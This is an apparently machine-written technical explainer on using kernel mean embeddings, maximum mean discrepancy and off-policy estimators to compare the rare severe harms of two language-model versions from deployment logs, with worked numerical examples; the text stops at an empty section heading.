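# Kernel mean embeddings for comparing the harms of two model versions from logged data

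## What do deployment logs reveal about a model that has not been released?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform from records that a different rule produced. Hospitals have records of the treatments doctors chose, and advertising firms have records of the ads their software placed. Trying a new rule on real people risks money or health, so analysts use the old data first. Most of this work estimates an average, such as expected revenue, but some estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2018) represents that distribution with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) extends the idea to more general decision rules.

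Before each release, the developer of an AI model wants to know whether the candidate model will increase rare, severe harms, but only the deployed model has a log of conversations. An average is a poor guide because a model can improve on almost every conversation and still get worse on the few that matter most. Researchers have tested the parts separately, but nobody appears to have published an application of kernel mean embeddings to severe harms across language-model versions. The closest experiments on text, in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2026), used clinical notes and film reviews that a language model wrote for the purpose.

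### A log with a hundred harms in it

Suppose a developer wants to replace its deployed model, the old version, with a new version. The old version's log holds 10 million conversations, and one in 100,000 ended in a severe harm, such as a user in a mental-health crisis being seriously injured after the model's reply. The log therefore holds about 100 harmful records.

These numbers are invented, but their size is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports indicators of suicidal ideation or intent in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. In 10 million single-message records, that would be about 5,000 and 1,000 records respectively, so the 100 harmful records are a small part of an already small group. Chance alone moves a count of 100 by about 10 either way, so a second log from the same version could easily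 contain 88 harmful records, or 113.

The labels are also unreliable. OpenAI compared detecting such conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the running example, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless record in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases. Human review only partly solves this, since the clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. The rest of the example makes the generous assumption that the 100 labels are correct.

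Each logged record is a triple $(x, a, y)$, where the context $x$ is the conversation so far, the response $a$ is the model's reply, and the outcome $y$ is a score or description of any harm that followed. A model version's policy is its probability distribution over responses in each context. The old version's policy is $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ and the new version's is $\pi(a \mid x)$.

For any response $a$ that some version might give, let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that would follow if the user received it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Each record in the log contains only one of them, the outcome of the response the old version gave. We can't observe the others, because nobody can return the same user to the same moment and give a different reply. This is known as the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

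The counterfactual harm distribution is the distribution of $Y(a)$ when the contexts come from the log and the responses come from the new version. In the running example, its most important feature is the share of severe harms, which is 1 in 100,000 for the old version and unknown for the new. Because the definition holds the contexts fixed, if the new version attracts different users or requests, its real harm rate will differ from the counterfactual one, and no adjustment to the old responses can correct for that.

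### Which outcomes can a developer observe?

How much stays hidden depends on what the developer decides to call $y$.

One choice of outcome is a grader's score of the response. The grader, usually another language model, reads the context and the reply and marks whether the reply was harmful. The score depends only on $x$ and $a$, so the developer can grade any response, including one that the new version writes and the old version never gave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI by regenerating the next reply in old conversations. For this kind of outcome, the log only has to supply realistic contexts.

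Later consequences for the user, by contrast, such as injury, financial loss or running a destructive command, exist only for the reply that the user read. The log has no consequences for responses the old version never gave, so an analyst can only extrapolate from similar responses. It often lacks them even for replies the old version did give, because the user closed the window.

The developer can also take $y$ to be a structured outcome, such as the user's next message or the rest of the conversation. This text holds more information than a score, and the log records it automatically. Leman and colleagues built their test for outcomes of this type. But the user writes part of the text, so the log can't show how the conversation would have continued after a response the old version never gave, just as it can't show whether an injury would have followed. Another model can play the user and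 produce a continuation, but this adds the assumption that the simulated user is realistic. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. However, they were predicting rates of model misbehavior, so their result is weak evidence that users' reactions hardly matter for injuries.

### The identifying assumptions

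For consequences and continuations, the step from the log to the counterfactual harm distribution rests on three assumptions.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the recorded response, so $y = Y(a)$, and it does not depend on which responses the model gave in other conversations.
- No unmeasured confounding: among records with the same context, the response is independent of the potential outcomes. Nothing outside $x$ influences both the reply and the harm.
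- Overlap: the old version sometimes gives every response that the new version would give, so $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$.

With these in hand the argument is short. For a fixed context and response,

$$P(Y(a) = y \mid x) = P(Y(a) = y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x, a).$$

The first equality uses the absence of unmeasured confounding: learning that the old version did give response $a$ tells the analyst nothing new about what $a$ would lead to. The second uses consistency. Overlap makes sure that the right-hand side describes records that can occur in the log at all. Averaging over the new version's responses, and then over the logged contexts, gives the counterfactual harm distribution:

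$$P_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, a)\Big].$$

Epidemiologists know this as the g-formula. The new version supplies $\pi$, and the log has to supply $P(y \mid x, a)$.

Papers differ in how much overlap they assume. Zenati and colleagues assume strong positivity, meaning that the old policy gives every possible action a probability above some fixed floor. A language model can't realistically meet this condition, because it spreads a total probability of one across an astronomical number of possible replies, so any floor would be practically zero. Leman and colleagues require the old policy to give positive probability only to actions that the compared policies could take. This is the version stated above and the one a developer can hope to meet. Even this condition can fail, because many deployments discard unlikely words during sampling, which sets the probability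 of a great many replies to exactly zero.

### How routing and user choice break them

Confounding is of little concern in the simplest deployment, where one model uses only the logged context and its words are sampled with randomness that is independent of the user. Large deployments are more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent. Mini versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the router also sent the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this routing works message by message, so one conversation can contain replies from several models.

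A router that reads only the conversation does not violate the assumption, since $x$ contains everything the router used, but variables outside the log can. Usage limits are one example, because someone who has been typing to a chatbot all night is more likely to reach the limit and quite possibly more likely to be in danger. Memory can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier conversations that make later replies more cautious and that OpenAI keeps only for a limited time. If a note expires before anyone assembles the data, the analyst sees a cautious reply and a harmed user without the history that explains both.

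In an invented example, 10,000 records have identical logged contexts, but a tenth of the users showed distress in an earlier conversation. The router has access to this information, but it is missing from the log.

| Earlier distress (not logged) | Response | Records | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Careful | 900 | 18 |
| Yes | Plain | 100 | 4 |
| No | Careful | 900 | 0 |
| No | Plain | 8,100 | 0 |

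Careful responses halve the rate of harm among distressed users, from 4% to 2%. But an analyst who doesn't know which users were distressed finds 18 harms among 1,800 careful responses and 4 among 8,200 plain ones, and concludes that careful responses are about twenty times as dangerous. A new version that gives more careful responses would then wrongly appear much more harmful. Ten times as many records would narrow the error bar without correcting the mistake.

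Users who pick their own model create the same bias, even without a router. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of coding assistants, where a repository's difficulty can affect both which assistant a programmer calls and whether the patch works. They prove that one can recover each model's average outcome by combining a simulator, which replays each model on stored contexts, with a small experiment that assigns models at random. The log then only reduces estimation error. Their proof covers single-round generation in which the user's hidden state affects the output only through the logged context and the choice of model, so it does not extend to long conversations. Rare harms are also hard to study this way, because if a harm occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a randomized experiment with 100,000 conversations would contain about one example.

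Memory also undermines consistency. If a reply on Monday changes the note that shapes Tuesday's reply, Tuesday's outcome depends on what the model did in another conversation, and the new version would have written different notes. This dependence means that a user's ten conversations are not independent records.

Overlap tends to fail on the riskiest requests because developers deliberately keep the model from answering them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system hands it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the log contains Opus 5's answer. A successor allowed to answer these requests itself would write things that Opus 5 would almost never write, and the log has no record of what people do with that text. The classifier also changes over time. Anthropic retrained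 it in August 2026 and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, so the same question could be handled under one policy in July and another in September. An analyst can separate the two periods if the log stores the classifier's version and its decision for each message, but otherwise has to treat a mix of policies as one.

### The density ratio

Where overlap holds, the old version's records can stand in for the new version's after a correction. The density ratio is the new version's probability of a response divided by the old version's, for the same context:

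$$w(x, a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}.$$

Since $\pi = \pi_0 \, w$, weighting each logged record by its ratio $w$ turns an average over the old version's responses into an average over the new version's.

Suppose the logs contain 10,000 records from a single context with two possible responses, a referral to a crisis line and a casual reply. The old version refers 90% of the time and the new version 60%. In the logs, 9 harms followed the 9,000 referrals and 10 followed the 1,000 casual replies, for a total of 19. The developer can estimate the new version's harms without releasing it by multiplying each count by the ratio of the new version's probability of that response to the old version's. The ratio is $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ for a referral and $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for a casual reply. The estimate is $9 \times 0.67 + 10 \times 4 \approx 46$ harms per 10,000 records, so the new version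 would cause more than twice as much harm in this context.

If the old version instead gives the casual reply only once in 1,000 times, the log holds about ten such replies, each with a ratio of 400. If 1% of casual replies lead to harm, there is about a 90% chance that none of those ten records contains harm, and the estimate then comes out near 6 in 10,000 when the true rate is still 46. Otherwise, each harmful record counts as 400. If the old version never gives the casual reply, the ratio's denominator is zero and the log has no data on that reply. Ratios are often much larger than 400 when replies run to several hundred words.

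Language models are unusual in that the ratio is computable in the first place. In medicine the denominator is a modelling problem of its own, because no doctor can state the probability with which she prescribed a drug. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word, and the product of these is the probability of the reply. With a router in front, the old policy becomes a mixture,

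$$\pi_0(a \mid x) = \sum_v \rho(v \mid x)\, \pi_v(a \mid x),$$

where $\rho(v \mid x)$ is the probability that the router picks model $v$. A developer who stored the routing probabilities can still compute it. Muandet and colleagues set up off-policy evaluation in just these terms: the designer knows the policies and can draw samples from them, while the distribution of outcomes given context and response is unknown and, by assumption, the same under both.

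Researchers without access to the old model's response probabilities have to estimate them or use methods that don't need them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used 23 sessions with a coaching chatbot and had to reconstruct the logging probabilities with fitted classifiers, even though the actions were only choices of tool and style. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the old policy as unknown and possibly a mixture of several model configurations. It avoids density ratios by simulating what the new agent would do. *OTROPE* (2026) also does without response probabilities, on the grounds that estimating the old policy from extra data is resource-intensive and can go wrong. A developer avoids these problems only while it still has the old weights, system prompts and sampling settings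 as well as the log.

Sampling from the new version is even easier. It could write a thousand replies overnight to each of the roughly 5,000 contexts with signs of suicidal intent. But no user has read these replies, so we must still estimate the outcome distribution $P(y \mid x, a)$ from the 10 million old records, of which 100 are harmful.

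## How can a kernel mean embedding represent a whole distribution of harms?

To estimate that outcome distribution, an analyst first needs a way to represent it. A histogram works for severity scores from 0 to 10, but not for texts such as the user's next message, because hardly any two messages are identical and almost every bar would have a height of one. A kernel mean embedding instead represents a distribution by the averages of many functions of the outcome, and the kernel determines which functions are averaged.

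### From features to an embedding

Suppose an analyst turns each severity score $y$ into three numbers, $\phi(y) = (1, \sqrt{2}\,y, y^2)$. Such a rule is a feature map. The kernel is the inner product of two scores' features, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up:

$$k(y, y') = 1 + 2yy' + y^2 y'^2 = (1 + yy')^2.$$

The last expression gives the answer without computing any features. That saves little work here, but some kernels have infinitely many features. One is the Gaussian kernel,

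$$k(y, y') = \exp\left(-\frac{(y - y')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.

A function $k$ is a kernel if it is symmetric and $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(y_i, y_j) \ge 0$ for any outcomes $y_i$ and real numbers $c_i$. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that every such function has a feature map, even when the outcomes are texts or graphs.

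Each kernel also defines a space of functions on outcomes, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space $\mathcal{H}$. For the kernel $(1 + yy')^2$ these are the quadratics $f(y) = a + by + cy^2$. Evaluating such a function at $y$ is the same as taking the inner product of $(a, b/\sqrt{2}, c)$ with the features of $y$. Writing $k(\cdot, y)$ for the features of $y$, the general rule is

$$f(y) = \langle f, k(\cdot, y) \rangle.$$

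This is the reproducing property. It matters because averages pass through inner products. The kernel mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is its average feature vector,

$$\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}[k(\cdot, Y)], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}[f(Y)] = \langle f, \mu_P \rangle$$

for every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$. An analyst who has the embedding can therefore read off the mean of any function in the space. With the quadratic kernel, the embedding amounts to the mean and variance of the scores. With a Gaussian kernel, each score contributes a bell curve centred on itself, and the embedding is the average of those curves, much like a smoothed histogram.

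### When do different distributions get different embeddings?

Suppose three invented distributions of severity each have three equally likely scores. The old version produces 3, 4 and 5, the new version produces 2, 2 and 8, and an alternative candidate produces 0, 6 and 6. All three distributions have a mean of 4.

A linear kernel, $k(y, y') = yy'$, has the score as its only feature, so its embedding is the mean, which is the same for all three distributions. The quadratic kernel also stores the average squared score, which separates the old version (16.7) from the new one (24). But the alternative candidate's average square is also 24, so the quadratic kernel doesn't distinguish 2, 2, 8 from 0, 6, 6, although only the first contains an 8. A polynomial kernel of higher degree stores more moments (averages of powers of the score), but for any degree, some different distributions share all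 the stored moments.

A kernel is characteristic if distinct distributions always get distinct embeddings. Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property on numbers and vectors, while linear and polynomial kernels do not. In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) proved a criterion for bounded, continuous kernels that depend only on the difference $y - y'$. Any such kernel is a mixture of waves, and it is characteristic exactly when the mixture includes waves from every range of frequencies.

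This guarantee doesn't ensure that the embeddings of different distributions are far apart. The Gaussian kernel includes every frequency but gives the high ones very little weight, so two distributions that differ only in fine detail have nearly the same embedding. Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that for a broad class of characteristic kernels, one can find two different distributions whose embeddings are as close as one likes, and so too close to tell apart with a finite sample.

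### The distance between two versions

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two embeddings. Write $P_0$ for the old version's outcome distribution and $P_\pi$ for the new version's, with embeddings $\mu_0$ and $\mu_\pi$. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0, P_\pi) = \|\mu_\pi - \mu_0\| = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[f(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(Y)] \Big).$$

The name comes from the right-hand side, which is the maximum difference between the two versions' means of $f$ over all functions $f$ in the unit ball of $\mathcal{H}$, those with norm at most 1. The two definitions agree because the difference in means is $\langle f, \mu_\pi - \mu_0 \rangle$. This is largest when $f$ has norm 1 and points in the same direction as $\mu_\pi - \mu_0$, and it then equals the norm of $\mu_\pi - \mu_0$. Without the limit on the norm, multiplying $f by a large number could make the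 difference arbitrarily large.

Given outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from one distribution and $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$ from the other, the sample formula uses only the kernel:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y'_i, y'_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y'_j).$$

The squared distance between the two embeddings is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. This formula is slightly biased upwards because it compares each outcome with itself, and an unbiased version drops those pairs. For an unreleased model version, the second group has to come from reweighting or modelling the old log.

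In the example, each list of scores is the entire distribution, so the formula gives the exact MMD. With the linear kernel, all three averages are $4 \times 4 = 16$, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 16 + 16 - 2 \times 16 = 0$. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, the similarity of two scores is $e^{-(y-y')^2/8}$, so the similarity of 5 and 8 is about 0.32. Averaging over all nine pairs gives 0.860 within the old version, 0.560 within the new version and 0.459 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.860 + 0.560 - 2 \times 0.459 \approx 0.50$ and the MMD is about 0.71.

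| Kernel | Old (3, 4, 5) against new (2, 2, 8) | New (2, 2, 8) against alternative (0, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 7.33 | 0 |
| Gaussian, width 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Gaussian, width 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian, width 20 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |

Distances from different kernels are in different units, so the quadratic kernel's 7.33 does not indicate a bigger change than the Gaussian distances do. The three Gaussian rows can be compared with each other because all of these kernels range from 0 to 1. At width 20, all the scores count as similar, and the kernel behaves almost like a linear one. At width 0.1, no two different scores count as similar. The distance in the first column would still be 0.94 if the new version's 8 were a 6, because the kernel no longer reflects that 8 is worse.

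MMD also has no sign, so a new version that removed the severe outcome would be just as far from the old one as a version that added it. The witness function, $\mu_\pi - \mu_0$, shows the direction of the change. After smoothing, it is positive at outcomes that are more common under the new version and negative at those that are less common. At width 2, it is about +0.17 at a score of 8 and −0.47 at a score of 4, so the new version has fewer middling outcomes and more severe ones.

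A witness function is easy to plot for a single score but not for vectors with hundreds of entries. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) instead search for a few locations where the two embeddings differ most reliably, in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*. They tested the method on papers from a machine-learning conference and on photographs of facial expressions, and the locations they found had a clear meaning to people. This would be more useful to a developer than the distance alone, because someone could read the conversations nearest to each location.

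### A test on means against a test on distributions

In a simulation for their 2018 paper on counterfactual embeddings, Muandet and colleagues ran the same MMD test with a linear kernel, which compares only means, and with a Gaussian kernel. Each simulated subject either received a treatment or did not. In the case designed so that comparing means would fail, the treatment raised or lowered each treated subject's outcome by 1 with equal probability, which left the mean unchanged. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times at a significance level of 0.01 and measured each test's power, the share of repetitions in which it detected the difference.

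| Effect of the treatment | Sample size | Power, test on means | Power, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean, different spread | 50 | 0.060 | 0.375 |
| Same mean, different spread | 100 | 0.158 | 0.818 |
| Higher mean | 50 or 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither test detected an effect when the treatment had none. In this simulation, the test that compared whole distributions did as well as the test of means when only the mean changed, and much better when only the spread changed.

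Two features of the experiment limit what a developer can learn from it. Muandet and colleagues could observe outcomes in both groups, which a developer can't do before release. The treatment also changed the outcome of every treated subject, splitting the distribution into two humps. That is much easier to detect than a harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000.

With equal means, the test on means should have rejected about 1% of the time, but at a sample size of 100 it rejected 15.8% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the linear kernel is unbounded. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) reports that tests with unbounded kernels often need large samples before their false-alarm rates are reliable.

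### How quickly does a sample embedding settle down?

Given $n$ independent outcomes from a distribution, the natural estimate of its embedding is the sample average,

$$\hat\mu_P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n k(\cdot, y_i).$$

The error of the estimated embedding shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, as with an ordinary average, so halving it takes four times as many records. For a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared error is $(1 - \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')])/n$, where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $P$. The typical error is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 records and about 0.0003 for 10 million. That is very accurate for the distribution as a whole, but moving one conversation in 100,000 from harmless to severe shifts the embedding by at most 0.000014, well below the 0.0003 bound.

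No estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. Statisticians already knew this for certain kernels on ordinary vectors, and Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) proved it for much more general spaces, and for MMD as well, in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*. The result matters here because a conversation is a sequence, and kernels also exist for sequences, sets and graphs.

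The rate is also a reason an analyst might prefer MMD to better-known distances. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, converges more slowly as outcomes gain dimensions, while the rate for MMD stays the same. But Muandet and colleagues caution in their survey that dimension can still affect the constants, and that the power of kernel tests can fall as dimension grows. A developer who represents each message by a thousand numbers should not expect samples as small as those in the simulation to be enough.

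The new version's embedding, estimated from the old log, generally converges more slowly. The sample formula is also impractical for large logs because it compares every pair of records, and 10 million records make about 50 trillion pairs. Random features, which the same survey describes, avoid these comparisons by replacing the kernel's infinite feature vector with a finite random one. The embedding then becomes a list of averages, which a computer can calculate in one pass through the log.

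### The kernel decides which harms are alike

For severity scores, the main decision is the kernel's width, $\sigma$. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance between pairs of outcomes. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) reports a simulation that varied the width in a test of whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerated amount. With 150 samples, the test's power was 0.330 at the median-heuristic width, 0.900 at 0.3 times that width, and 0.037 at twice the median-heuristic width.

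If nearly every conversation has a severity of 0, the median distance between two records is also 0, and the median heuristic gives no usable kernel width. The developer then has to decide how far apart two severities must be to count as different harms.

Other adjustments express what the developer cares about. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* suggests adding a small Gaussian term to a linear kernel, which gives differences in means the most weight but keeps the kernel characteristic. The survey by Muandet and colleagues describes multiplying a characteristic kernel by a positive weight for each of the two outcomes, which gives $g(y)\,k(y, y')\,g(y')$. The result is still characteristic as long as $g$ is continuous and bounded, so an analyst can let $g$ grow with severity.

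A kernel on severity scores, whatever its width, compares only how bad outcomes were. If a suicide attempt and the loss of someone's life savings both score 9, a new version could cause one in place of the other and the MMD would be 0. With a kernel on harm categories, the MMD would be positive. The simplest such kernel equals 1 if two outcomes are in the same category and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the two versions' category rates. But if wiped hard drives and wiped servers are separate categories, this kernel treats them as no more alike than a wiped hard drive and an overdose.

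A kernel on text can preserve more information. One type counts the substrings that two texts share, with a positive weight for every possible substring, and is characteristic on a finite set of strings. But it measures similarity in wording. "I took all the pills" shares many more substrings with "I didn't take all the pills" than with "I swallowed the whole bottle", which is closer in meaning.

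The usual remedy is to convert each text into a vector, called a text embedding, with a neural network and then apply a Gaussian kernel to the vectors. The kernel can distinguish any two different distributions of vectors, but not necessarily any two distributions of texts, because the network may give a report of an overdose and a joke about one almost the same vector. Analysts can also learn the kernel from data.

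Text kernels also have the opposite fault of picking up changes unrelated to harm. If the new version is friendlier and more users reply with "thanks", the distribution of next messages changes and the MMD rises, even though nobody was harmed. Multiplying a text kernel by a severity kernel gives a kernel on pairs of text and severity, under which two outcomes are similar only if they read alike and are about equally severe. But thank-you messages still make up most of the data, so the developer would also have to weight outcomes by severity or leave harmless conversations out of the comparison.

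## How is the new version's harm distribution estimated from the old version's logs?

Once the developer has chosen a kernel, the old version's embedding is an average over the log. The new version has no logged outcomes, so its embedding $\mu_\pi$ has to be estimated by weighting the old version's outcomes. An analyst can set the weights by regression, which uses outcomes from similar conversations, or by the density ratio. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. All of these methods need the identifying assumptions of consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

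### Regression on similar conversations

The conditional mean embedding is the average feature vector of the outcomes that follow response $a$ in context $x$:

$$\mu(x, a) = \mathbb{E}[k(\cdot, Y) \mid x, a].$$

Averaging it over the new version's responses and the logged contexts gives the embedding the developer wants:

$$\mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mu(x, a)\Big].$$

This is the g-formula with embeddings in place of probabilities. Muandet and colleagues call the embedding of a counterfactual distribution a counterfactual mean embedding. They introduced it for medical-style questions such as what outcomes treated patients would have had without the treatment. To answer that question, the analyst learns how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics in the untreated group, then applies the result to the characteristics of the treated group. For off-policy evaluation,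 they replace the characteristics with the pair $(x, a)$. The analyst learns how outcomes depend on these pairs in the old version's log, then applies the result to the pairs that the new version produces.

The learning step is kernel ridge regression. Ordinary regression predicts a number, whereas here the target for each record is the feature vector $k(\cdot, y_i)$. The method needs a second kernel, $\kappa$, which scores how similar two context–response pairs are. Among the functions $F$ that this kernel allows, the analyst picks the one that minimises

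$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|k(\cdot, y_i) - F(x_i, a_i)\big\|^2 + \varepsilon \|F\|^2.$$

The constant $\varepsilon > 0$ penalises functions that bend sharply to fit individual records. The solution is a weighted sum of the logged outcomes' features,

$$\hat\mu(x, a) = \sum_{i=1}^n b_i(x, a)\, k(\cdot, y_i), \qquad b(x, a) = (K + n\varepsilon I)^{-1} \kappa(x, a),$$

where $\kappa(x, a)$ lists the similarity of $(x, a)$ to each logged pair and $K$ holds the similarities between logged pairs. The inverse matrix corrects for repetition. If ten records are nearly identical, they share roughly the weight that one of them would have received alone.

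Muandet and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called kernel policy evaluation:

1. Take the $n$ logged records, and let the new version reply to logged contexts to produce $m$ new pairs $(x'_j, a'_j)$.
2. Compute the $n \times n$ matrix $K$ of similarities between logged pairs, and the $n \times m$ matrix $\tilde K$ of similarities between logged and new pairs.
3. Compute the weights $\beta = (K + n\varepsilon I)^{-1} \tilde K \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector whose $m$ entries all equal $1/m$.
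4. Return the embedding $\hat\mu_\pi = \sum_i \beta_i\, k(\cdot, y_i)$.

The estimated harm rate is the sum of $\beta_i$ over the harmful records. The method doesn't use the old version's response probabilities, so it also works for a developer who has lost them. When there are only a few possible responses, Zenati and colleagues replace the sampled responses in step 1 with an exact sum over all responses, weighted by $\pi(a \mid x)$. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so its developer has to sample.

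The estimate depends heavily on the kernel $\kappa$. Muandet and colleagues multiply a Gaussian kernel on contexts by a Gaussian kernel on responses, so two context-response pairs count as similar only if both their contexts and their responses are similar. For conversations, the inputs to these kernels would be text embeddings, which may barely distinguish a reply that recommends 500 mg of a drug from one that recommends 5,000 mg. If so, the regression would predict nearly the same harm for both.

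The penalty is also hard to tune for rare harms. Analysts usually choose $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which compares prediction errors on held-out records. In a log with one harm per 100,000 conversations, a model that always predicts no harm has a mean squared error of only 0.00001, so smoothing away all the harms barely increases the cross-validation error.

### Why some of the weights are negative

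The regression weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Suppose a single number describes each context–response pair, with two logged pairs at 0 and 1 and the new version's pair at 2. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and $n\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are −0.26 for the record at 0 and 0.69 for the record at 1. The first weight is negative because the regression extrapolates the trend from 0 to 1 out to 2. If only the record at 0 is harmful, the estimated harm rate is −26%.

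These weights sum to 0.43 rather than 1 because the penalty shrinks the whole embedding towards zero. The shrinkage increases with distance from the logged pairs. For a new pair at 5, both weights are smaller than 0.0005, so the estimated harm rate is practically zero whatever the logged outcomes were. *Bayesian Counterfactual Mean Embeddings and Off-Policy Evaluation* (Martinez-Taboada and Sejdinovic, 2022) describes this effect for inputs that move steadily away from the logged ones. The error is dangerous for a developer because it makes replies unlike anything in the log look harmless. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't help, as it gives −1.2 and 2.2 for the pair at 5.

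Martinez-Taboada and Sejdinovic's remedy is to report uncertainty alongside the estimate. They model the conditional mean embedding as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and update it with the logged data. As the new inputs move away from that data, the estimate still falls to zero, but its variance returns to its level before the update. A developer would then see a low harm estimate with a very wide error bar.

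### The cost of comparing every pair

Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so doubling the number of logged records multiplies the computation by about eight. For 10 million records, $K$ has $10^{14}$ entries, which would fill about 800 terabytes at eight bytes each. Inverting it would take about $10^{21}$ operations.

Muandet and colleagues point to two standard approximations. The Nyström method compares each record with a limited set of landmark records instead of with every other record. With 10,000 landmarks, the calculation takes about $10^{15}$ operations, a million times fewer than without the approximation. Applying random Fourier features to $\kappa$ turns the problem into an ordinary ridge regression on a finite list of numbers.

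Either approximation can blur rare harms. If an analyst draws 10,000 landmarks at random from the 10 million records, the chance that they include any of the 100 harmful conversations is about 10%. The regression still uses the harmful outcomes, but it has little ability to change sharply around those conversations. The analyst could add the harmful conversations as landmarks, along with similar harmless ones.

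### Weighting by the density ratio

The weighted estimator multiplies each logged outcome's features by the record's density ratio $w_i = w(x_i, a_i)$ and averages:

$$\hat\mu_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, k(\cdot, y_i).$$

It is unbiased, because $\pi_0 w = \pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\, k(\cdot, Y)] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, w(x, a)\, \mu(x, a)\Big]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mu(x, a)\Big] = \mu_\pi.$$

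Muandet and colleagues proved the same result for experiments with two treatments and known treatment probabilities. The correct estimate divides the sum by the total number of records, but their printed formula divides it by the number of treated subjects, which would double the estimate in an experiment that treats half of its subjects.

This estimator needs the old version's response probabilities, but no kernel on conversations, penalty or matrix inversion. It can't use data on one reply to estimate the harm of a similar one. If the new version would phrase a dangerous suggestion slightly differently, the ratio for the logged phrasing may be close to zero, even though users would have reacted the same way to both.

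The weights are never negative, and their expected average is 1. In a particular log, though, they may average 0.7 or 1.6, and the estimated probabilities then add up to that same number. Dividing by $\sum_i w_i$ instead of $n$ makes the total 1 but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

Muandet and colleagues compared kernel regression with this self-normalised form of weighting on a simulated website that recommends lists of items. They varied how much the new policy differed from the old one and measured the error in the predicted click rate. Every method became less accurate as the policies diverged, but kernel regression lost the least accuracy and was the most accurate in most settings. Its accuracy fell faster than that of weighting as the number of user features grew. This matters for conversations because a text embedding has hundreds of entries or more. The weighting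 method was also given the true probabilities, which was an advantage.

Kernel regression again did best in most conditions on search-engine data from Microsoft, where the old and new policies' top-ten lists shared only 2.5 links on average. Weighting did especially badly when the new policy always chose the same list for a query, because only logged lists that matched it exactly had a ratio above zero. Both experiments used a linear kernel on outcomes, so they tested predictions of an average reward and provide little evidence of how well the method recovers the rest of the distribution.

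### Combining the two

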